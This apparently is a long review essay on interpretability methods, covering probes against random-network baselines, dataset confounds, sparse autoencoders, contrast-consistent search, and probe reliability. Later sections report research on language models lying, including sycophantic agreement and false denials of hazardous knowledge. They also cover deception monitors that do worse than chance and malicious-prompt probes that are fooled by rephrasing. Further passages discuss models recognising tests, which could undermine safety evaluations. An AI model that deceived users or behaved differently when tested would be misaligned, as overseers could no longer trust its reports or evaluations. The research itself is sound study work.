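Even with random weights, BERT looks up the same vector every time a word occurs. Random vectors with 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a probe can usually tell them apart. If the probe learns weights that give a positive number for "wonderful" and a negative one for "awful", applying those weights to the average of a sentence's vectors amounts to counting its good and bad words. The random layers blur this information but don't erase it, partly because each layer of BERT adds its output to the state it receives instead of replacing it.

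Random layers can also make a property easier to read. In the Othello example, no linear probe can get a disc's color from m (whose disc it is) and b (whose turn it is), because the color depends on their product. Suppose that m and b first pass through a hidden layer in which one unit computes max(0, m + b) and another computes max(0, −m − b). These units sum to 2 when m and b are equal and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on this layer can read the color. Random weights won't produce exactly these two units, but if the layer has enough random units, a linear probe can nearly always combine some of them to read the color.

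Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state the general result, which follows from older work on random features. Let z(x) be a list of k properties of an input x, and let f(x) be a vector of d random features of x. For any error ε and any probability δ, if d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a linear map W with

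E‖W f(x) − z(x)‖² ≤ ε

and it is enough that

d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ)

Here K is the largest value a feature can take, and R measures how complicated the properties are for this type of feature. The theorem covers any property that is a weighted average over all possible features of the type, which includes most smooth functions of the input. The proof replaces this average with one over the d features the network happens to have, which act as a random sample, and the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 10%, 1,000 features are enough when k, K and R all equal 1.

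In principle, this makes a high probe score easy to achieve. But the theorem guarantees only that W exists, not that a researcher can find it from a few thousand examples. R may also be enormous for a property that takes a lot of computation to extract from the raw input. Whether random features work well at the widths of real networks is therefore an empirical question, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge.

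In one simulation, each input began as a pair of numbers z between −1 and 1. Each pair was passed through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and a small two-layer network received only the results. Some networks were left untrained, while others were trained to output z through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Once the networks had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered z almost perfectly from the untrained ones, so its score could no longer distinguish them from networks that had learned to recover z.

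### Predicting the state from the property

To separate them, Kutluozen and colleagues turned the probe round. *Reverse predictivity* measures how well the properties predict the whole internal state:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − W_rev z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

where W_rev and μ are the linear map and constant that fit best. Researchers who compare networks with brains use the same idea, for instance in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), which predicts neurons from a model's units and the units from the neurons.

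Suppose a state has 768 uncorrelated values with equal variance, two of which are the properties of interest. A forward probe, which predicts the properties from the state, recovers both perfectly. A reverse probe, which predicts the state from the properties, has an R² of only 0.003, because the properties account for 2/768 of the state's variance. The reverse R² approaches 1 only if the properties account for nearly all of that variance.

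In the simulation, networks with 1,024 units gave these results:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

The two trained networks differ even though both solve the task perfectly. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this difference to weight decay. Reading z from a direction in which the state barely varies requires large readout weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training moves z into the directions in which the state varies most. A researcher who found z laid out along the two main axes of such a network would have found real structure, but a training setting produced it and the task didn't require it.

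They then turned to pretrained image models. Their own dataset, SVG-World, consists of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals at known positions. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no attributes, and the other three datasets show a single simple object. Since a few properties can never account for a state that varies in hundreds of directions, they also divided reverse R² by a ceiling,

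C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the state's principal components, from largest to smallest, and r is the number of independent properties. The table compares DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta, with the same architecture under random weights. The first number in each cell is for the pretrained model and the second for the random one.

| Dataset | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
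|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-World | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |

On SVG-World, a random network gets a forward R² of 0.66, which many readers would take as decent evidence of a representation if they saw it alone. Pretraining raises this score, but it raises the reverse score by a far larger proportion. All six pretrained transformers that Kutluozen and colleagues tried on SVG-World beat their random versions on reverse R², by 0.145 to 0.235.

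On two of the single-object datasets, the random network scores much higher than the pretrained one, even after division by the ceiling. This happens because the object's position and color account for most of the variation in the pixels when a picture shows one object against a plain background, and a random network that hardly changes its input preserves that variation. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes already have a reverse R² of 0.84. The comparison also depends on how the researcher codes the properties. On 3D Shapes, the pretrained model scores 0.559 below its random versions when hues are coded as points on a circle, but 0.075 above them when every property is coded as a number on a scale. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a low score can rule out the strong claim that the probed properties dominate the state, but that a high score can't establish it.

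I think the evidence suggests that a low reverse R² shouldn't much worry someone who has a good probe result, unless the claim was about the network's main axes.

 

Within the DINOv3 family, larger models decode positions better (forward R² rises from 0.855 to 0.914), but positions account for less of their variance (reverse R² falls from 0.257 to 0.169). A general-purpose model has many other things to represent. A property can also strongly affect a model's output while taking up little of its representation. For example, Hao and Linzen reversed BERT's choice of verb by changing eight of 768 dimensions.

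### Sparse autoencoders

The same problem affects *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), a popular method that needs no labels. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's internal states from a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit will match one recognisable concept. An SAE can have tens of thousands of units, so researchers let a language model explain each one and then score how well the explanation predicts where the unit is active.

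Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The explanation scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, which suggests that consistent word vectors are enough to produce units that are easy to explain. One unit from an untrained model responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or people.

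Heap and colleagues did find a difference between SAEs for trained and random models. The number of different words that activate each unit grew in the later layers of trained models but not in those of random ones. The average explanation score hides this difference, because a unit for a single word is at least as easy to explain as a unit for an abstract idea. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and froze parts of the SAE at random values. The explanation scores were again close, at 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones.

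Other findings do hold up when compared with random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in the raw dimensions of three language models. On a random version of Qwen 3.5-4B, the average score fell from 0.801 to 0.608, and none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75. On a random version of Mistral 7B, 11 of them did. The paper attributes the scores above 0.5 to similarities between word embeddings that persist through the random layers.

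### What a random network can rule out

A random network is a fair null model for the claim that training produced a result, but a poor one for the claim that a property is decodable, because a property can be decodable from a random network too. Comparing against a random network also can't show whether a trained network uses the property, since the trained network may rely on information that random weights would also have preserved.

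A comparison with an untrained network can be unfair even when it tests the right claim. Kutluozen and colleagues first probed the random DINOv3 on SVG-World with the same default penalty on probe weights that they used for the pretrained model, and got a forward R² of 0.33. When they chose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation, the random network's score doubled to 0.66, while the pretrained model's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The random features had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the probe needed larger weights to read them, and the fixed penalty lowered its score more. Heap and colleagues guarded against a related problem by drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The resulting networks resembled the trained models more closely than Pythia did at its actual initialization.

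A fully random network is also a low bar, because it lacks everything that training provides. A trained model might beat it on a probe for grammatical number merely because it has learned which words are common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lists several other null models, which suit narrower claims:

| Null model | What a better score from the trained network supports |
|---|---|
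| All weights random | Training contributed something |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | The layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers re-initialised | Training of that block contributed something |
| Partly trained network | The result depends on later training |

Re-initialising one part of a network is a more informative control than randomising all of it when the claim is about that part. Suppose a probe reads grammatical number from BERT's sixth layer, and a researcher wants to claim that this layer computes it. The researcher can keep the first five layers, randomise the sixth, and train a new probe on its output. If the score hardly changes, the sixth layer was probably just passing the information on. If the score drops, the result is harder to interpret, because the random weights may have scrambled information that the trained layer merely preserved.

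A partly trained network avoids that damage because all its layers have developed together. It is most useful when the behavior appears late in training. If an early checkpoint still gets subject-verb agreement wrong, but a probe recovers grammatical number from it as well as from the final network, the probe's score is not evidence of the mechanism that later produces correct agreement.

Researchers can go further and compare a network with others that were trained on something else. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, compares each network with five untrained ones and with networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the results from these networks. Shuffling a concept's values across positions was useless as a control in that study, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even a random network's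 outputs have, so every concept passed easily. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict people's brain responses to language, uses models with random weights only as a reference point. Its main comparison is between models trained on simple stories and models trained on computer code. Both kinds are trained and evaluated in the same way, so a difference between them must come from the training data.

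## Can the dataset produce the finding?

Control tasks and random networks can't detect a problem in the dataset itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents politeness, and collects polite sentences from business letters and rude ones from internet comments. A probe can separate the two groups just by recognising business letters. It will probably pass both controls, because the network did learn to tell business letters from comments, but the researcher would be wrong to call this difference politeness.

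The type of text is a *confound* here, a feature that varies with the property under study and could explain the result instead. Common confounds in probing studies are an example's source, format, length and vocabulary.

### Three types of reasoning from three benchmarks

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, for deduction (drawing conclusions from rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). As is common in such studies, they took each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, so type and benchmark were completely confounded. The dataset contained 250 logic problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 science questions from ARC-Challenge, and 250 items from αNLI, which asks for the better explanation of two observations. A linear probe on the last position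 of the prompt identified the type with 100% accuracy at layer 32.

The probe may have learned only to recognise the benchmarks. LogiQA questions come with a passage, for example, and αNLI questions have two answer options while the others have four. The probe must also have used cues other than the number of options, because it still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly when Sahoo and colleagues left αNLI out. The rise in accuracy from near chance in the early layers isn't evidence of reasoning either. Every prompt ended with the same words, so the state at the end of the prompt held almost nothing about the question until later layers had copied information into it.

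Sahoo and colleagues go further and claim that the separation comes entirely from format. Their main evidence is a regression that predicts each internal state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's answer. They subtracted these predictions from the states and trained a new probe on what remained. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, which is chance.

This fall was guaranteed because the benchmark and the reasoning type are the same variable in their dataset, so removing one removes the other. Suppose one of Qwen's units were a perfect deduction detector, with a value of 1 on every deductive question and 0 on the rest. The regression would predict that unit's value exactly from the benchmark, and subtracting the prediction would leave 0 on every question.

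The same thing happens to any linear signal. Regressing on the benchmark subtracts from each state the average state of its benchmark, so the residuals rᵢ average to zero within each reasoning type. When the three types are equally common, the gradient of a linear probe's training loss for type k, starting from zero weights, is

Σᵢ (1/3 − [yᵢ = k]) rᵢ = 0

where [yᵢ = k] is 1 if question i has type k and 0 otherwise. The loss is convex, so a zero gradient means that zero weights are optimal, and the probe can do no better than guess. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which subtracts slightly less than the full average, but this changes little.) They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression without the benchmark to future work.

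Their other evidence is weaker. They compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They interpret this as a largely uniform way of reasoning, but with 750 questions the difference is about five standard errors, so the written reasoning varies somewhat with the benchmark. One of their checks also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options gets 33.3% of the types right. It should get about 67%, because it can identify every αNLI question and get half of the others right by assigning them all to one of the two remaining types.

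So the 100% accuracy is no evidence that Qwen represents types of reasoning, and the fall to chance is no evidence that it doesn't.

### Separating the label from its source

To answer the question, a researcher would have to change the dataset, for example by writing all three types of question in the same format, on the same topics and with the same number of options, so that the format doesn't predict the type. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for a different property. It probed for what a user's request requires of an AI system, which it divided into eight classes using three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether that information needs to be processed, and whether the request changes something in the world, as a booking does. Half of the training data consisted of families of requests that share a scenario,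 with one request from each class in every family, so that a probe couldn't predict the class by recognising the scenario.

Researchers can also train a probe on some sources and test it on others. For a probe that distinguishes deduction from abduction, they could train on LogiQA and αNLI and test on FOLIO and AbductionRules. A probe that had only learned to recognise LogiQA should then fail. But a transfer test rules out only the confounds that change between training and testing. If every abductive question in both pairs of benchmarks had two options, a probe could still pass by relying on the number of options.

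*Rift* (2026), for example, trains a probe on a small Qwen model to distinguish lies from honest answers about one subject, such as history, and tests it on others, such as geography and science. The probe transfers perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance.) But every prompt for a lie opens with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt is a short, direct question. The paper concedes that the probe may have learned this difference in template, which stays the same across subjects.

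### Text-only baselines

A cheaper check is to compare the probe with a text-only classifier, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* did. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of such a classifier a *floor*, and the best score that anyone could get from the full input a *ceiling*. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

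Garg computed baseline scores, or floors, for four well-known claims about language models. For text, the baseline used short sequences of characters or words. For Othello, it tracked which player had placed each disc but not which discs had been flipped.

| What the probe predicts | Simple baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Othello discs as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello discs as mine, yours or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
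| Locations of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a chatbot's user | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Truth of statements about translation, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The Othello results strengthen the case for the "mine" and "yours" labels. A linear probe with the old labels did worse than a baseline that ignores flips, while the probe with the new labels closed 92% of the gap. The results for place names are mixed. For places around the world, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61 because names in one region tend to look alike, but the published probes still closed 63% to 77% of the gap on world and US places. Within New York City, the probes showed no clear improvement over spelling, because many entries contain the name of a borough.

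The conversations used for the user-attribute probes came from a language model playing users with known attributes, and the prompts led it to reveal those attributes. When the text already states the answer, a text-only baseline scores high and a probe can hardly beat it. As Garg points out, the probes' scores therefore don't show whether the chatbot represents its user.

A text classifier and a probe could also reach the same score using different cues, so researchers have to change the cues to find out which ones a probe relies on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect malicious prompts. On seven models, the probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A naive Bayes classifier, which just counts words and short phrases, exceeded 95% in most cases. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make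 the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probe labelled only 4% as malicious. The requests were harmless both times, so the probe was responding mainly to the phrasing.

The same probes often failed on new datasets. Wang and colleagues trained one on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate forbidden questions from ordinary instructions. It was 99.4% accurate on held-out examples, but it flagged none of the malicious prompts in another dataset, HarmBench. A high threshold alone can't explain this, because the probe flagged about 10% of the harmless prompts in a third dataset. The probe may have learned partly to tell questions from instructions.

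Other probes do outperform text-only baselines. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests, each testing one of the three properties, with wording that suggests the wrong class. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look something up, but the request states the number it asks for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified 79.09% of the requests correctly, compared with 61.82% to 62.27% for three text-only baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings from a separate pretrained model. This is good evidence that Llama's states contain more information about these requirements than simple features of the wording do.

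The size of the advantage depends on the property, however:

| Property | Best text-only baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside information | 64.94% | 72.73% |
| Needs processing | 55.71% | 67.14% |
| Changes something in the world | 79.45% | 97.26% |

The largest gain is on whether a request changes the world, which is the property closest to the wording because Choo and colleagues label it strictly by the request's verbs. The probes were also misled to some extent, since their accuracy on all three properties at once fell from 94.02% on ordinary requests to 60.45% on the misleading ones.

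### Breaking the correlation

Some confounds are impossible to remove from natural text. For example, grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe for grammaticality might only detect the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reversed this relationship in the training data by drawing grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would learn the wrong rule and fail on ordinary sentences. Across 25 models, accuracy never fell by more than 3.19 percentage points.

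This test is much more informative than the regression on reasoning types, because some grammatical sentences are improbable, which makes it possible to separate grammaticality from probability. The reasoning dataset contained no deductive questions from αNLI, so reasoning type was confounded with the source of the questions.

Li and Kim also probed the states just before the error in a sentence. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at "likes", so a probe on the state at "dogs" should not detect it, and it didn't. Probes trained on one kind of grammatical error usually worked on others too. Similarity between datasets in length, vocabulary and internal states explained some of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy remained well above chance after Li and Kim removed the contribution of similarity.

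Grammaticality still overlaps with other properties in these models. About 11% of the probes trained on grammaticality also picked up properties such as plausibility or truth, compared with 56% that carried over to other grammatical errors. The standard for picking up a property was lenient, since a probe had to beat one trained on shuffled labels by only five percentage points. The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, passed for 13.4% of 67 grammatical datasets, while a Qwen model with 14 billion passed for 94.0%. The evidence for a general representation of grammaticality is therefore strong mainly for the larger models.

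### Searching for truth without labels

Confounds arise because labels vary with other features, so a method that needs no labels might seem to avoid them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed one such method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), to find out what a model knows even when its answers are false. They turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺, which answers "Yes", and x⁻, which answers "No". A linear probe assigns each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises

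L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

averaged over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rules out the lazy solution of assigning 50% to everything, since it is zero only if one of the two texts has a probability of 0.

Averaged over five models, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

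They argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this is wrong. Take any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, and write it as 1 or 0. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

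Any feature that flips between the two texts satisfies the objective, whether or not it relates to truth. The simplest such feature is whether the text ends in "Yes". Burns and colleagues knew about this feature and removed it by subtracting the average "Yes" state from the state of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" state from the state of each "No" text, but this doesn't remove the other features that flip.

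The proof shows that wrong solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and ran CCS on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one experiment, they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many runs, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly.

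The combination of the word and the answer flips between the two texts of a pair, even though the word is the same in both. Examples of such combinations are "positive" with "Banana" and "negative" with "Shed". A linear probe can't compute such a combination from its separate parts, as the Othello example showed, so Chinchilla's states must already have contained it.

A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and the model had to infer her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS runs still predicted her answer. Farquhar and colleagues note that even these results don't show that the probe tracks beliefs. When the prompt states Alice's opinion,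 the probe might only check whether two words match.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the states still contained the information about the reviews. Without labels, the search found whichever suitable feature was most prominent in the dataset. In line with this, CCS made much the same predictions as a simple method that takes the main direction of variation in the differences between paired states.

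### Truth and deception probes on new data

Recent work mostly trains truth probes with labels and tests whether they transfer to other datasets. There is fairly good evidence that these probes detect more than wording. In the last row of the table of floors, Garg's text baseline was at chance after a change of topic, but the probe was 97% accurate. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about translation, the baseline scored 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 to 0.99.

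It matters whether a truth probe is trained on both affirmative and negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes only on simple affirmative factual statements. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on, but in layers 4 to 10 they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). This would be expected if the early layers represent whether two things go together. "Paris" and "France" go together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

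Allowing only two labels, true and false, can also hide a probe's errors on statements that are neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that two-way probes often confidently labelled such statements as true or false.

Lies are harder to detect than false statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for false statements, so a true statement counted as the lie.

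*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) trained a linear probe on labelled examples of deception and tested it on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The paper compared this probe with others trained on half of each test set.

| What the model lies about | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
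| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful setting | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the transferred probe scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. A monitor built on it would do worse than chance at detecting that kind of lie.

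These failures may mean that the network represents each kind of lie separately, or that it has a general representation that the probe missed because something else predicted the labels in the training data. Ying and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which general and specific directions coexist. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. But its training data included every kind of lie they tested it on. With 8,192 dimensions, the probe could have combined a separate cue for each dataset, so the result doesn't establish that the direction is general. Testing the probe on a kind of lie left out of its training would be more convincing.

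The results in the right-hand column of the table are open to a similar doubt. In the last row, every lie is a denial of knowledge, so a probe that detects denials could score well without detecting deception. Moustafa and colleagues' comparison probes also had an advantage, because they read the model's states after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive.

If there are different kinds of deception, matching a probe to each might help. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds improved the AUC by 0.032, while the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. But they picked the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit on what a monitor could gain.

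A third explanation is that the network itself represents truth less clearly in unfamiliar text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to statements, negated them, rearranged their word order and translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered text to separate this explanation from a failure of the probe. On the original version of a simple true-or-false dataset, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. Across ten models, the new probes did worse as the text became less like the model's training data, even on questions that the model answered correctly. Some of this decline may come from damage to the statements, since heavy typos can make a sentence unreadable. But because the probes were retrained, the decline cannot be explained by an old probe using the wrong direction for the altered text.

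A probe's score can fall even when the network has lost nothing. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for how precise the studies were overall. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The share of the gap that the probe covered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

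### One neuron, several meanings

The choice of dataset matters even when researchers use neither labels nor a probe. To interpret a single neuron, they often collect the sentences on which it is most active and look for what those sentences share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels were about people taking out or handling objects. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but misleading interpretation.

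Neuron 221 is typical of the 25 neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined, which had an average of 2.5 different meanings each across four collections of text. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random, so they weren't just imagining the patterns. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there is no reason to expect BERT to use for anything in particular.

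BERT represents similar sentences with similar states, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so a linear classifier can identify which one a sentence came from. The same direction therefore leads to song titles in one collection and to dates in another.

Some meanings carry over from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common along each neuron's direction. They found such trends for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both, twice as many as expected by chance.

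## How much does a score depend on wording, metric and analysis choices?

Researchers who agree on the model, the data and the question still have to choose the prompt wording, the metric and the layer to report. Papers often mention these choices only briefly, but they can affect a score more than the choice of model does.

### Do larger models recognise tests better?

A language model that recognises when someone is testing it might behave differently, which would make safety evaluations unreliable. Several groups have therefore looked for signs of this recognition in models' internal states. They take the difference between a model's average states on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that describe ordinary use, and measure how well this *difference-of-means direction* separates new test-like prompts from real user requests. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that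 separation improves with model size, while Manek (2026) reported that it worsens.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël asked whether wording alone could produce this disagreement. Noël wrote six announcements of an evaluation and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put exactly the same task text inside every one. Each pair gave a direction in each of four Qwen2.5 models, which Noël scored on 400 prompts labelled as tests or real use:

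score = max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

A score of 0 means chance performance, and 0.5 means perfect separation. The three pairs below use the same announcement, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
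| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Larger models appeared to recognise tests better than smaller ones when the description was of an agent, but worse when it was of a chat. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

A correlation over four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts into random halves and computed every pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so the differences between wordings mostly don't come from the choice of test prompts. The split doesn't test whether any of the trends would extend to other models.

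The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions computed from the same pair of framings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. The first figure is high partly because each task appears on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancels out. The second is still well above the near-zero cosine expected for unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The framings therefore have something in common, although it could be the tone of such announcements rather than the idea of a test.

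### Why more test prompts don't help

Noël analysed the scores with *generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on how someone takes them. Suppose several examiners mark students' essays. An examiner who is equally harsh with everyone still ranks the students correctly. But if examiners disagree about which students are better, the ranking depends on who marks the essays, and giving one examiner more essays won't fix that. Here the models are the students, the framings are the examiners and the test prompts are the essays.

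With k framings and n blocks of test prompts, the reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf / k + σ²_mi / n + σ²_res / kn)

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, σ²_mi is the same for test prompts, and σ²_res is the remainder. If we set σ²_m to 1, Noël's results imply that σ²_mf is about 45 and σ²_mi about 3.4. With one framing, even unlimited test prompts leave a reliability of 1/(1 + 45), or about 0.02. Unlimited framings with the study's four blocks of test prompts would raise it to 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. The conventional standard is 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would reach it if models really differed as much as their published scores suggest.

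Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. In a second analysis, Noël also varied details that published descriptions leave open, such as which layers to include, which tokens to drop before averaging, and how a file encodes line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, the line-break encoding alone changed the sign of a headline result.

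These percentages depend heavily on the design. The four models belong to one family and may recognise tests about equally well, so even a good measure might attribute little variance to differences between them. When Noël repeated the study on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, the models' share of the variance rose to 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Some framings still gave a positive trend and others a negative one in each family, but 83% gave a positive trend for OLMo-2, so most researchers would have agreed on the direction for that family.

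Noël also wrote all the framings, and wording accounts for more of the variance when the framings are more varied. Noël replies that both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs, but this is a weak defence because that range runs from −0.99 to +0.94 and would include almost any correlation. The framings also differ in more than whether a test is taking place, since an agent's job and a private chat are different situations. Still, one reasonable rewording is enough to reverse a trend, whether or not the framings are typical.

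### Directions that carry no information about testing

The 400 scoring prompts are also easy to separate without knowing anything about tests. The test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are ordinary requests, so a classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.993. To see how well a meaningless direction would do, Noël used the prompts that Manek had published, which come in pairs with states aᵢ and bᵢ. Manek's direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël reversed a random selection of them first:

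d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is randomly +1 or −1

This removes the direction's meaning and keeps everything else, much as a control task does for a trained probe.

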